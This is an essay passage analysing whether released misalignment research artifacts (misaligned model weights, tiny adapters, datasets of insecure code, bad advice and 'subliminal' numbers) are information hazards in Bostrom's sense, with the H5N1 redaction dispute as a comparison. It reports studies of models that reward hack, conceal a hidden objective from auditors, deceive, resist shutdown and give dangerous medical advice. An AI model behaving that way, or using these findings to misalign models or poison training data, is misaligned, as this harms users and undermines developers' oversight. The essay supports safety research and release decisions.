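# Information hazard categories applied to published research on misaligned AI models

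## What misalignment research releases, and what an information hazard is

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and sorted such hazards into types, taking most of his examples from war, commerce and private life. AI safety research has since produced a kind of case he did not discuss. Some researchers train AI models to deceive, cheat or work against their users, to study how such behaviour arises and how to detect it. They call the behaviour misalignment, which in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) means roughly an AI's tendency to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. The researchers usually publish what they learned, and many also publish materials such as the code, the training data and the model itself. Bostrom's types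 can help identify which of these could cause harm, and how.

A project from March 2026 shows how much one release can contain. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute, rebuilds an experiment that the AI company Anthropic had described the year before. Anthropic had trained its own models on programming tasks and found that models which learned to cheat on the tests (called reward hacking) also misbehaved in ways unrelated to programming. The institute's team had neither Anthropic's models nor the details of its training, so they used four models that anyone can download. These models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but their wider misbehaviour was patchy. One of the worst framed a colleague in 65% of the trials of one test, but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials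 in the three others.

The team published the finding as an article and released some of the misaligned models, the synthetic documents describing the cheats (they had generated about 70,000), the programming tasks with their built-in loopholes, the code for running and testing the models, and all the prompts and settings. The reason they gave for withholding the training code was that it depends on the institute's internal computing systems, not that releasing it would be unsafe. They wrote a step-by-step guide to repeating the training with public software instead.

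Several of these items may be hazardous. The models misbehave, though so far only by producing text in staged tests. The synthetic documents may pose a risk because, as Golechha and colleagues themselves remark, documents about reward hacking could easily slip into the data on which developers train future models, and may already have done so. The guide would let a stranger repeat the work. Others can use the finding without any of the files, as the institute did with Anthropic's finding. Deciding which items, if any, are hazardous requires knowing what each one is and what it adds to the others.

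### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. After training, the weights contain what the model has learned. The smallest of the institute's models has seven billion weights.

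Developers do most of this work in pre-training, when they run the model through billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Fine-tuning on a different dataset can make a model worse, and a small group can afford to do it because somebody else has already paid for the pre-training. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zürich trained eight downloadable models on each of thirteen datasets that induce misalignment, which produced 104 misaligned versions. They also trained harmless versions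 for comparison.

Many such projects leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour when loaded with it. The weights of one layer form a matrix, W, and changing all of it means learning a second matrix of the same size. An adapter of the common "low-rank" sort replaces that second matrix with the product of two thin ones, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers, while a 4,000 by 10 B and a 10 by 4,000 A together hold 80,000, or 0.5% as many. An adapter is therefore easy to store and send, but it is useless without the base model it was trained for.

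A model's weights can't be run on their own. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if its developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units the model processes), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. For models derived from popular open ones, most of the other parts are already online, so a researcher who posts only the new weights has in practice posted a working model.

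### Why anyone builds a misaligned model

Alignment researchers use the phrase "model organism" for an AI model deliberately trained to show a particular kind of misalignment. They borrowed it from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice in the hope that what they learn will carry over to harder cases. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, as Golechha and colleagues admit. A biologist can check a result from mice against human patients, but the dangerous future AI models do not exist yet, and nobody knows what they will look like. The institute's team therefore use other criteria to judge a model organism. The behaviour should be likely to arise in reality and serious if it does. The training should resemble a way a real developer might produce the same fault by accident. The organism should also be cheap to make, so that researchers can try many variations quickly. These aims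 conflict with one another, and making an organism cheap for researchers also makes it cheap for anyone else who reads the recipe.

Researchers use these models to test detection methods. When a method finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the method may have failed or there may have been nothing to find. With a model organism, the experimenter knows what there is to find. Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective and asked them to discover it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring system that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later reproduced it on a public model with 70 billion weights. They released the result with its training data because they thought more public models of this kind would speed up auditing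 research. In their trials, automated questioning got the model to confess at the earlier stages of its training, but almost never after the last stage, which had taught it to conceal what it was doing. Examining the model's internal activity worked better. It revealed a pattern that was active when the model exploited the flaws, although the group were unsure whether this would have led an auditor to the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, have since released 56 models for the same purpose.

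### Five outputs, and what each adds

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework of March 2024, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reproduces, divides a model release into 17 components, including the research paper, datasets and configuration file. For assessing harm, five kinds of output cover nearly everything misalignment projects publish: findings, method descriptions, code, datasets and weights. They differ in what a recipient can do with them.

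A finding in misalignment research is a statement that models trained in a certain way misbehave in a certain way. Someone who learns it knows that trying to reproduce the misbehavior is worth the trouble and roughly where to begin, but still has to work out the procedure, obtain a model and pay for the computing.

A method description spares readers much of the work of developing the method themselves. The institute's team learned from Anthropic's account of its experiment which stages of training to run and in what order, and used the same prompts. It is harder to say how much the missing details mattered. Golechha and colleagues list Anthropic's undisclosed training data and algorithms among the possible reasons their own models misbehaved less consistently, along with other factors such as model size. A description can also remain useful when one of its steps is replaced. When Sheshadri,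 Gupta and colleagues reproduced the model with the hidden objective, they replaced one demanding stage of the original training with a simpler technique, and the model still learned to exploit the flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

Released code lets people carry out steps they could not have programmed themselves, and it saves those who could have written it weeks of work and a number of mistakes. But code has very different uses. The software that Domingues and colleagues released tests for eight sorts of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items, whereas training code produces a misaligned model. Withholding training code does not always achieve much. The institute published none, yet its researchers expect others to replicate the results easily with a public software library.

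A dataset adds the freedom to choose which model to train. The ETH group's 104 training runs show this directly, since they used the same thirteen datasets on all eight models. The group had not built these models, and the datasets' makers had mostly not had them in mind. The group also traced the effect to the datasets' bad answers. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, it had a twin with identical prompts and well-behaved answers, and models trained on the twins showed almost none of the effect. A recipient of one of these datasets therefore gets the bad answers, which a list of its questions would not supply.

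Anyone who receives a model's weights can run, inspect and modify the model without having to train one first. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) depends on such access. It compares the internal changes that training made in three published model organisms, each from a separate training run, and finds that the changes point in nearly the same direction, with a similarity index of 0.90, against 0.11 for matched random adapters. This measurement could not have been made by querying the models through a website. Release is also permanent, because anyone who has downloaded the weights keeps them even if the hosting platform deletes its copy. Such deletion still deters many casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

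Some items fit more than one of these kinds. The institute published transcripts of its models misbehaving, which a reader will take as evidence for the finding. But a large enough collection of transcripts could also serve as a dataset, because developers routinely train one model on the outputs of another, a technique known as distillation.

### Bostrom's definition and its two limits

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that "may cause harm or ...". Because the definition includes potential dissemination, a set of model weights on a laboratory's server can be an information hazard before anyone decides whether to publish it.

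The definition applies only to true information. Bostrom sets aside the harm that falsehoods do because he considers much of it obvious. Much of the material in misalignment research is false. Researchers have induced misalignment with files of wrong medical advice, and the institute's synthetic documents include fake news articles. An example in Bostrom's paper suggests that such material can still fall under the definition. Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and that he must do whatever it commands, but he doesn't know that it commands the faithful to drink sea water. If someone tells him about the passage, he is harmed by the true information that the scripture contains this command. Similarly, a file of wrong medical advice can convey the truth that training a model on this text makes it misbehave. The bad advice that the trained model gives a patient is simply false,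 so it falls outside the definition even if the earlier transfer of the dataset fell inside it.

The definition also identifies a risk without measuring it. Bostrom declines to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or to compare them with the benefits of the same information, and he says that anyone who wants to draw conclusions about policy would have to do both. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, points out in a summary of the concept that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The group recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when there is no specific reason to expect harm, only a sense that one should keep the possibility in mind, and it advises against applying the label to a whole field such as biology. The same caution applies to model organisms.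 Calling a released model an information hazard means that somebody can trace a path from the release to some harm, but that path may be improbable and the release may still be worth making.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers knowledge that harms third parties as well as knowledge that harms the person who has it. Some people misuse the term by reserving it for the second kind, such as a spoiler that hurts someone who wanted to enjoy a film. Any harm from published research on misaligned models would mostly fall on third parties.

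### Sorting by mode and by effect

Bostrom sorts information hazards twice. His first scheme goes by transfer mode, the form in which information passes from one party to another. It has six members:

- Data hazard: spreading specific data creates a risk. His examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
- Idea hazard: spreading a general idea creates a risk even without the details, as the idea of a fission bomb might for a capable physicist.
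- Attention hazard: pointing to a particularly potent idea or piece of data raises the risk even though it is already known.
- Template hazard: presenting something that others can imitate, such as a process, an organisational structure or a bad role model, creates a risk.
- Signaling hazard: an action or statement indirectly reveals some hidden quality of the person behind it, and this creates a risk.
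- Evocation hazard: the particular way of presenting some content can set off undesirable mental states.

The second scheme classifies information hazards by their effect, meaning who is harmed and how. Bostrom groups the effects under six headings. Adversarial risks include the enemy hazard, in which information strengthens someone who may attack us. Risks to social organisation and markets include information that upsets the shared expectations on which a useful norm depends. Risks of irrationality and error include the corrupting influence of bad role models, and risks to valuable states and activities include spoilers and bad news. Risks from information technology systems range from computer viruses to a government database that works as designed and thereby helps a later tyrant. Finally, risks from development arise when progress in a field brings capabilities that turn out to have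 bad consequences, whoever holds them.

Bostrom means readers to classify a hazard by both its transfer mode and its effect. Take the weights of a model organism, and suppose their mode is data. If a hostile group uses the file to sabotage a particular rival, the effect is an enemy hazard. If the file makes it a little easier for many people to build deceptive systems, the effect is a development hazard, though the mode is still data. This is one reason the transfer modes suit publication decisions better than the effects do. A researcher chooses whether to post a dataset or only describe it, but has much less control over who downloads it and for what purpose.

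Bostrom's second scheme also includes "artificial intelligence hazard", a category that is easy to misapply to misalignment research. He means a danger that comes from the cognitive sophistication of the program itself, and he adds that a program would have to be very advanced before its own ingenuity posed a significant threat. A model with seven billion weights that cheats on programming tests is far less advanced than that. The hazards of publishing it depend on what people, including the developers of later models, do with the information.

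### What Bostrom says about responses

The last part of his paper lists ways to respond, starting with doing nothing. He thinks this is best in many cases, since the benefits of information may outweigh its harms so heavily that society still invests too little in finding and sharing it. People can tolerate some risks or insure against them. A milder measure than suppression is to put less effort into discovering and spreading certain kinds of information. When the problem is that people know only part of the information, telling them more may help. In other cases it may be enough to choose carefully the format and context in which information is shared.

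Bostrom mentions bans, censorship, disinformation, encryption and secrecy as ways to restrict information, but he is wary of them. He notes that policies of secrecy have often served the people who keep the secrets, and that clumsy suppression can draw attention to what it was supposed to hide. Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, for example, made a rather dull book a bestseller. AI developers can restrict access more selectively than a ban would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access to a model, from no outside access to unconditional downloads of weights, data and code. At levels in between, outsiders can put questions to the model through an application or fine-tune it on the developer's own machines.

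Bostrom does not prescribe a fixed way to handle any of the six transfer modes. He tentatively suggests a few responses based on a hazard's effect. These are more information for some hazards that arise when one party to a bargain knows more than the other, and a careful choice of format for information that distracts. He puts policy beyond the paper's scope and closes by describing two opposed attitudes without choosing between them. One is to let outsiders help decide which areas of knowledge to promote or impede, and the other is to defend free inquiry while conceding that it has costs. A rule such as "publish the idea and withhold the data" therefore needs a justification from outside his paper.

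## Training datasets as data hazards

Bostrom's two examples of data hazards, a deadly pathogen's genome and a thermonuclear weapon design, suggest a narrower category than his definition, which read literally covers almost any file with a harmful use. Few people could work out either one themselves, so anyone who receives it skips the stage that stops nearly everybody. His separate category for ideas, which are risky even without the details, makes sense only if the details in a data hazard are hard to figure out. A recipient could also act on either example without much further discovery. His definition requires hazardous data to be specific, and it seems fair to add that they must also be hard to reproduce and directly usable.

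How usable a training dataset is depends on what else people have. Bostrom points out that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the Spanish flu are already public, which worries him because DNA synthesis machines keep getting better and easier to obtain. Without such a machine, a genome is of little use to a terrorist. A training dataset similarly needs a base model and some computing power, both of which are easy to get.

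### Specific and usable, but often cheap to make

Misalignment datasets are specific. Domingues and colleagues collected 49 dataset files from the research literature. For 41 of them, earlier work had reported emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow harmful task. Most of the files hold several thousand examples, and their subjects range from car maintenance to political opinions.

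A dataset's exact contents affect whether training on it causes misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. After training on this dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The researchers then kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for vulnerable code, for example for a class. Models trained on that version did not become misaligned in the same way. Someone who knew only that insecure code causes the effect could easily build the wrong dataset.

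It is harder to judge whether the files are directly usable. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can use one the same day, but the effect varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues measure it as the share of the possible increase in misbehaviour that training produced, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst attainable rate. Averaged over their thirteen datasets, the figure was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, between 0.197 and 0.306 for five other models, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The evidence is mixed on whether the files are losing their effect on newer models. Gemma and Qwen were the newest models in the test, but Betley and colleagues found that among OpenAI's models the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 20% with GPT-4o to about 50% with the later GPT-4.1. The adapters also left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain its low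 figure.

These datasets are of little use to a person who wants a model's help with a crime. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shifted least of the eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measured. The datasets are more useful to somebody who wants other people to run an untrustworthy model, or who hopes to slip bad examples into another developer's training data. Both are real possibilities, though causing an injury this way takes more steps than it does with a weapon blueprint.

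Many of these datasets are easy to reproduce, which is the main weakness in the case for treating them as hazards. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their datasets of medical, sporting and financial advice, which are among the best known in the field. Anyone who can describe such a dataset in a sentence can ask a language model for another, so withholding the text protects very little. It is harder to find out whether a particular dataset works, because that requires training a model on it and testing the result.

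*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for datasets that read like ordinary training material but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. Only dozens of examples existed before, and researchers had either built them by hand for a paper or found them by accident. The search yielded 9,119 candidates, and 6,575 of them still had their side effect when a stricter judge scored them again. Those 6,575 cover eight behaviours, including threatening the user and resisting shutdown. Nobody could get this collection by asking a chatbot for it, because the search had to train and test a small model repeatedly. But most of the expense was computing time, which is getting cheaper. Unlike a file of bad investment tips, a dataset of this sort meets the "costly to reproduce" condition today, but it may not for long.

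### The objection to plain text

Turner, Soligo and colleagues released their three datasets in June 2025, along with their code and trained models. Each example pairs an innocent question with a harmful answer. In the discussion below the announcement, one reader called it "terribly unwise" to leave such files online as plain text, where any scraper (a program that copies web pages in bulk) might find them. The reader didn't think harm was likely, but saw no reason to risk it when compressing the files would keep out simple scrapers. A second reader doubted that compression was enough, because a scraper built for a leading AI laboratory probably unzips whatever it finds. This reader proposed encrypting the archive and printing the password in the README, the repository's instruction page. GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, had already been released this way.

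The authors agreed that harm was unlikely and that the fix was easy. They first zipped the datasets and later encrypted them. The encryption should cause human users little trouble. When another reader complained that they could not find the password, a team member replied that it was in the README.

A more general tool came out of the same worry. Alex Turner (no relation is implied by the shared surname) offered $500 for simple, open software that would harden datasets against scraping, and three others raised the total to $2,500. Edward Turner was one of the three people who built it. The tool, easy-dataset-share, puts a file behind a web page that checks whether the visitor is a browser with a person in front of it, which at most means clicking a box. It also packages the file with several protections:

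- A robots.txt file, which tells well-behaved scrapers to stay away.
- Terms of service that forbid training AI models on the data.
- Canary strings, which are unique markers placed in the text. If a later model can complete one, its developer probably trained it on the file.
- A hash, or digital fingerprint, with which users can check that their copy is intact.

Turner acknowledges that these protections are limited. Commercial services can get a scraper past the browser check for a tiny fraction of a cent per attempt. The robots.txt file and the terms depend on good faith, though the terms may have some legal weight, and anyone can remove the canary strings. The developers considered requiring visitors to sign in with a Google account, which would have linked each download to a name, but left that for a later version.

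These measures guard against an accident in which a developer's scraper collects the dataset and a later model learns from it. They do not keep the dataset from a person who wants it, and nobody involved thought they would. Anthropic had just disclosed a similar accident, in which about 250,000 transcripts from one of its own misalignment papers got into the training data of a new model. Bostrom's list of effects has a separate category for this kind of harm, the information system hazard, where the behaviour of a non-human system "can be adversely affected by some informational inputs". His examples of data hazards involve people who obtain a genome or a blueprint and then do something with it, whereas a scraper can collect a file without understanding it or having a use for it.

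The effort needed to produce a dataset affects the risk of misuse but not the risk of contamination. Scrapers collect files regardless of how long they took to make, so a dataset that anyone could regenerate can still contaminate a training corpus. Encrypting the bad-advice datasets was therefore sensible, even though they were so easy to regenerate that keeping them secret would have done almost nothing to prevent misuse. The encryption shouldn't be counted as a safeguard against misuse anyway, because the password is public.

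### Data that look harmless

Readers can see what is wrong with the medical dataset by opening it, but files from two other experiments contain much less that is visibly wrong.

Betley and colleagues told a language model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They deleted the instruction, kept the numbers and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. They asked the resulting models eight ordinary questions, such as what they would wish for, in three formats. One format presented the questions alone, and the other two added constraints that made them look more like the number tasks. The models gave misaligned answers, most often in the format closest to the training data. GPT-4o without this training gave none. Training on numbers from a model with no instruction, or from one told to be a helpful assistant, had almost no effect.

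The "evil numbers" dataset is a weaker case of hidden harm than it first appears, because a careful reader would notice how many of its numbers have ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. Its effect is also uneven. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. It reports that test questions drew more evil answers when they were closer to the training data in the base model's internal representation. The average rank correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. If this explanation holds, a file of numbers would do most of its damage to a model that goes on working with numbers, and less to one that discusses unrelated topics such as dinner parties.

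In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a reader inspecting the dataset has even less to find. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then have it continue number sequences. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples without seeing the instruction, and the researchers then ask it about its favourite animal. In their tests with wolves, the untrained model named the animal in 8.9% of its answers, while a student could reach 50.4%, even though its training data never mentioned wolves.

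But the effect is fragile. The 50.4% came from a student tested with the same standing instruction it was trained with, a line stating the model's name and maker. When the testers changed or removed that line, the rate never exceeded 20%. The effect did not appear at all for dolphins. It faded when the adapter was too small or too large, and disappeared when the group trained all the model's weights instead of an adapter. The group calls it an unstable channel for passing on behaviour. Still, it matters for the cost condition that repeating the data generation with a different random seed changed the outcome much more than repeating the training did. Two files from the same recipe are therefore not equally potent, and a tested file is more useful than the recipe.

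Passing on a fondness for wolves is also different from passing on misalignment. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which a teacher model passed on a statistically significant amount of misalignment, though researchers still disagree about the mechanism. In their search, Ye and colleagues found that subliminal methods worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviours.

Ye and colleagues' collection is better evidence that harmful data can look harmless. One of their datasets consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, which a judge rated as natural as real training material, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. The group asked machine learning researchers to read datasets and pick, from a list of eight, a behaviour that each would cause. Most datasets cause several, so random guessing would have been right half the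 time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials.

A leading language model did better than the researchers, scoring 86%, partly because it often named resistance to shutdown, which two thirds of the datasets in the study happen to cause. When only the behaviour the search had targeted counted, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. The side effects were often modest, and some did not recur when the group trained on the same file again. Still, 72% of the datasets worked on all five other models the group tried, as did 53% of those that had fooled every automated reader.

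Data can therefore be hazardous even when inspection finds nothing wrong. A pathogen's genome is similar in that reading the sequence is harmless, and the danger comes from what a suitable machine can do with it. But biologists can compare an unknown sequence with those of known pathogens, while AI developers have had no such reference collection. The dependable test is to train a model on the dataset and observe its behaviour, which reveals only the behaviours that someone thought to test for. Ye and colleagues recount that Anthropic learned only after deployment that a dataset of business skills had made its Claude Opus 4.7 model more dishonest.

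A record of where files like these came from is a better guide to their risk than their contents. If the wolf numbers are accurately labeled, a developer will know to leave them out of training and would otherwise have no reason to. The label would also help a saboteur by identifying files that work and that a reviewer is likely to miss. On balance, it still seems worth having, because developers could train on unlabeled files by accident.

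### Redaction and controlled access

Scientists who handle hazardous data usually redact the dangerous details before publication or keep the full data in a repository restricted to approved users. Much of the debate about both practices goes back to a 2011–2012 dispute over H5N1 bird flu, a virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads from person to person. Two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Madison, Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group submitted its paper to *Nature*.

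In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to publish the idea and withhold the data. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full versions would get them through a separate channel.

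The plan failed within months. Nobody had set up the separate channel or settled who would run it or who would qualify. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in September. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March, the US board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. It now thought that the papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains in nature. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

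Later proposals would set up the missing channel in advance. James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink argued in *PLOS Biology* in 2022 that the small part of biology with serious potential for misuse could keep its data and code in access-controlled repositories while everything else stayed open. Some biosecurity researchers now want several tiers of access to the data used to train biological AI models, with closer checks on users as the potential harm increases. Human genetics has used two tiers for years. In dbGaP, a database run by the US National Institutes of Health, anyone can see summary results, but a committee must approve each request for individual records. This restriction is meant to protect study participants' privacy, so its success is only weak evidence that a similar one would stop someone intent on misuse.

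Redaction works poorly for most misalignment datasets. It made some sense for H5N1 research because working out the missing details would have taken months of skilled laboratory work. If a paper describes a set of harmful financial advice but leaves out the answers, a language model can generate replacements within hours. Redaction hinders honest researchers more than people who would misuse the data, because the researchers can no longer check the result on the same data. It might be useful for datasets that took a long search to produce, if the description gives readers little help in recreating them.

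Controlled access suits hazardous training datasets better than a public password. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face let a dataset's owner require users to log in, share contact details and wait for approval. This is a stronger barrier to scrapers, and it leaves a record of who took the file. It can't prevent an approved user from passing on a copy. It also does little to prevent misuse when applicants could generate an equivalent dataset themselves, so vetting should focus on datasets that are hard to reproduce.

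Tiers for datasets would need a different basis from those in biology, where a regulator can start from a list of pathogens. A dataset's subject is a poor guide to its hazard, because ordinary questions can teach a model to act distressed. It would be better to base tiers on how strongly a file changes a model, how many models it changes, and how often readers fail to predict the change. Ye and colleagues have measured much of this for their collection. They released the whole collection openly, with the scores, because they want others to build tools that catch such data before training. That is a good reason, and open release gets the files to the most people who might build such tools. But the scores would also let a saboteur sort the files by how well they escape notice, and a repository that approved its users could have served most of the tool-builders.

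The clearest lesson of the H5N1 affair is that restrictions need to be considered early. The board made its recommendation after the experiments were finished and the papers were with the journals, when no place existed to hold the restricted versions. A misalignment team that uploads its datasets on the day of the announcement leaves no time to consider restricting them. Turner, Soligo and colleagues encrypted their datasets only after the plain text had been publicly available online.

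## Released weights: specific data or a working object

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues password-protected their bad-advice datasets but left the models they had trained on them open to anyone. The password was only meant to keep scrapers from collecting the datasets, which could then end up in other models' training data. A file of weights isn't text, so a developer is very unlikely to train on one by accident. The danger with weights is that someone will run them, and a released model already misbehaves, whereas a dataset does nothing until somebody trains a model on it. Other fields have customs for handling dangerous data and dangerous objects, and weights share features with both.

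### The released models

The team wanted better models for studying emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had made their most misaligned open model by training a 32-billion-weight programming model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, on insecure code. It gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time. A third of its answers were incoherent, and it often replied with code to questions that weren't about code.

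Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned nine models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. All nine became misaligned on every dataset. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and 99% of answers were coherent, compared with 67% for the insecure-code model. Even a Llama model with one billion weights gave misaligned answers 9% of the time. Google's Gemma models were harder to misalign than the others. Most of the released files are adapters, but the effect does not depend on using one. When the team retrained all the weights of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, it gave misaligned answers up to 36% of the time.

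The models' coherence matters to the hazard as well as to the science. These models give bad advice fluently, so they could mislead people in a way that a model answering a question about marriage with Python code could not. One researcher who welcomed the release said that amateurs had already posted supposedly misaligned models online, but that those didn't seem to work.

Another reader doubted that the misalignment was as broad as the team thought, since the models had learned to give bad advice and most of the test questions invited advice. The team replied that recommending the wrong vitamin is very different from telling someone to start a pyramid scheme. The argument matters for theories of how models generalise, but less for judging the release, because ordinary users often ask for advice.

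### Weights as a data hazard

A weights file easily fits Bostrom's definition of a data hazard. It is completely specific because it contains the value of every parameter in the model. It is also more directly usable than a training dataset, because the recipient doesn't have to train a model or check whether the training worked.

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but this doesn't exclude released weights. A single weight of 0.0137 makes no claim about the world, so it can be neither true nor false, but his own examples make no such claim either. The letters of a genome assert nothing by themselves, and a blueprint for a bomb that nobody has built doesn't describe any existing bomb. Excluding weights for this reason would also exclude the genome and the blueprint. A statement about the weights can still be true, just as a statement about a file of wrong medical advice can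 be. Here the statement is that a model with these weights misbehaves, which anyone can check by running the model.

A footnote in Bostrom's paper supports a better objection. He sets aside utterances that do harm by being performed, such as a dictator's order to invade a country, because the order transmits "information" only in a trivial sense. Weights also take effect by being carried out, when a computer multiplies its inputs by them. But the order works only because of who gives it, while weights behave the same way for everyone who runs them, much as a blueprint yields the same device for everyone who can build it.

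### Weights as a working object

Biologists distinguish between a pathogen's sequence and a live sample, which spares its recipient the work of making the pathogen. Weights are more like the sample, since a person who downloads a small model can start asking it questions within minutes. If Bostrom's category is for things that people still have to build, then calling weights "data" overstates how much work is left.

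Released weights are ready to use, like a sample, but they are harder to control. A laboratory can count its vials, lock them in a freezer and destroy them all. Weights can be copied as easily as a sequence, and the sender keeps the original. An inventory is useful for weights on a developer's own servers, but it stops being reliable after the first public download.

Weights may still fall within the typology. Bostrom's risks from information technology include computer viruses, worms and Trojan horses, which, like weights, are ready to run. He evidently thought information could include working software.

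Adapters are less clearly complete objects, because they do nothing without a base model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, compare them to software plug-ins. When the base model is public, as Qwen and Llama are, attaching the adapter takes a few lines of code. An adapter for GPT-4o would be useless outside OpenAI, which has never released that model's weights. How close an adapter is to a working object therefore depends on whether people can get its base model.

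### Weights as an "artificial intelligence hazard"

A misaligned model might seem to fit Bostrom's category of "artificial intelligence hazard", a threat that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication. His summary table puts this category under information system hazards, but he says in the text that it generally does not belong there. He thinks the risks that come from intelligence are so varied that grouping them with crashes and viruses would explain little. He makes an exception for cases such as a virus that infects an AI's operating system. He says risks from AI can also count as development hazards, like those from any other potentially dangerous technology.

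Treating released weights as a working object has some appeal because the model's own behaviour does part of the harm. The Hugging Face user cds-jb published *em-bad_medical-broad*, a model trained on the medical dataset of Turner, Soligo and colleagues, along with some of its answers. When asked how to improve one's health quickly, the model recommended belladonna, a poisonous plant, for aches and pains. Someone who downloaded the model could get that answer without wanting it. But producing such an answer takes no ingenuity, and a misprint in a herbal could do the same damage.

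The label "artificial intelligence hazard" could become appropriate if somebody trained a much more capable open model in the same way. Most of the model's ability would then come from the base model, which its developer had already released, and the fine-tuning would supply the bad disposition. Even then, the label would describe the effect of releasing the file, and the transfer mode would still be data. "Data hazard" better describes the models that researchers have released so far, although these data can be used without building anything from them.

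### An adapter of 18,944 numbers

Turner, Soligo and colleagues also looked for the smallest change that would misalign a model. They found that a single adapter on one matrix in one of the 48 layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was enough. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on the sports advice, 16% on the medical advice and 21.5% on the financial advice. More than 99.5% of their answers were coherent.

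The size of this adapter follows from the dimensions of the matrix, W, which turns 13,824 inputs into 5,120 outputs:

- W holds 5,120 × 13,824 = 70,778,880 numbers.
- The adapter has rank 1, which means that B is a single column of 5,120 numbers and A is a single row of 13,824. Their product, BA, has the same shape as W.
- B and A together hold 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 numbers, or about 0.027% as many as W.

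The adapter contains about 19,000 numbers, roughly as many as there are letters in the Ebola genome. At two bytes a number, it takes up about 38 kilobytes. The base model's weight files, as Qwen published them, take up about 29.6 gigabytes, nearly 800,000 times as much. Printed at 500 numbers to a page, the adapter would fill 38 pages, so a researcher could put it in an appendix and a reader could scan it back into a computer.

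Whether so small a file differs from a description of it depends on how much the description specifies. The sentence "one small adapter can misalign this model" reports a finding, but nobody could work out the adapter's 18,944 numbers from it. An account of the training tells readers how to make an adapter with a similar effect, though probably not this one. A description exact enough to reproduce this adapter without repeating its training would have to give every number, and would therefore be the adapter. By contrast, even an exact description of a virus is still text that somebody has to turn into a virus.

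This supports treating weights as data, and it applies equally to the 29.6-gigabyte model and the 38-kilobyte adapter. The adapter is small enough to attach to an email or paste into a forum post, so removing it from the platform that first hosted it achieves even less than removing a large model would.

### BadLlama and GPT-4chan

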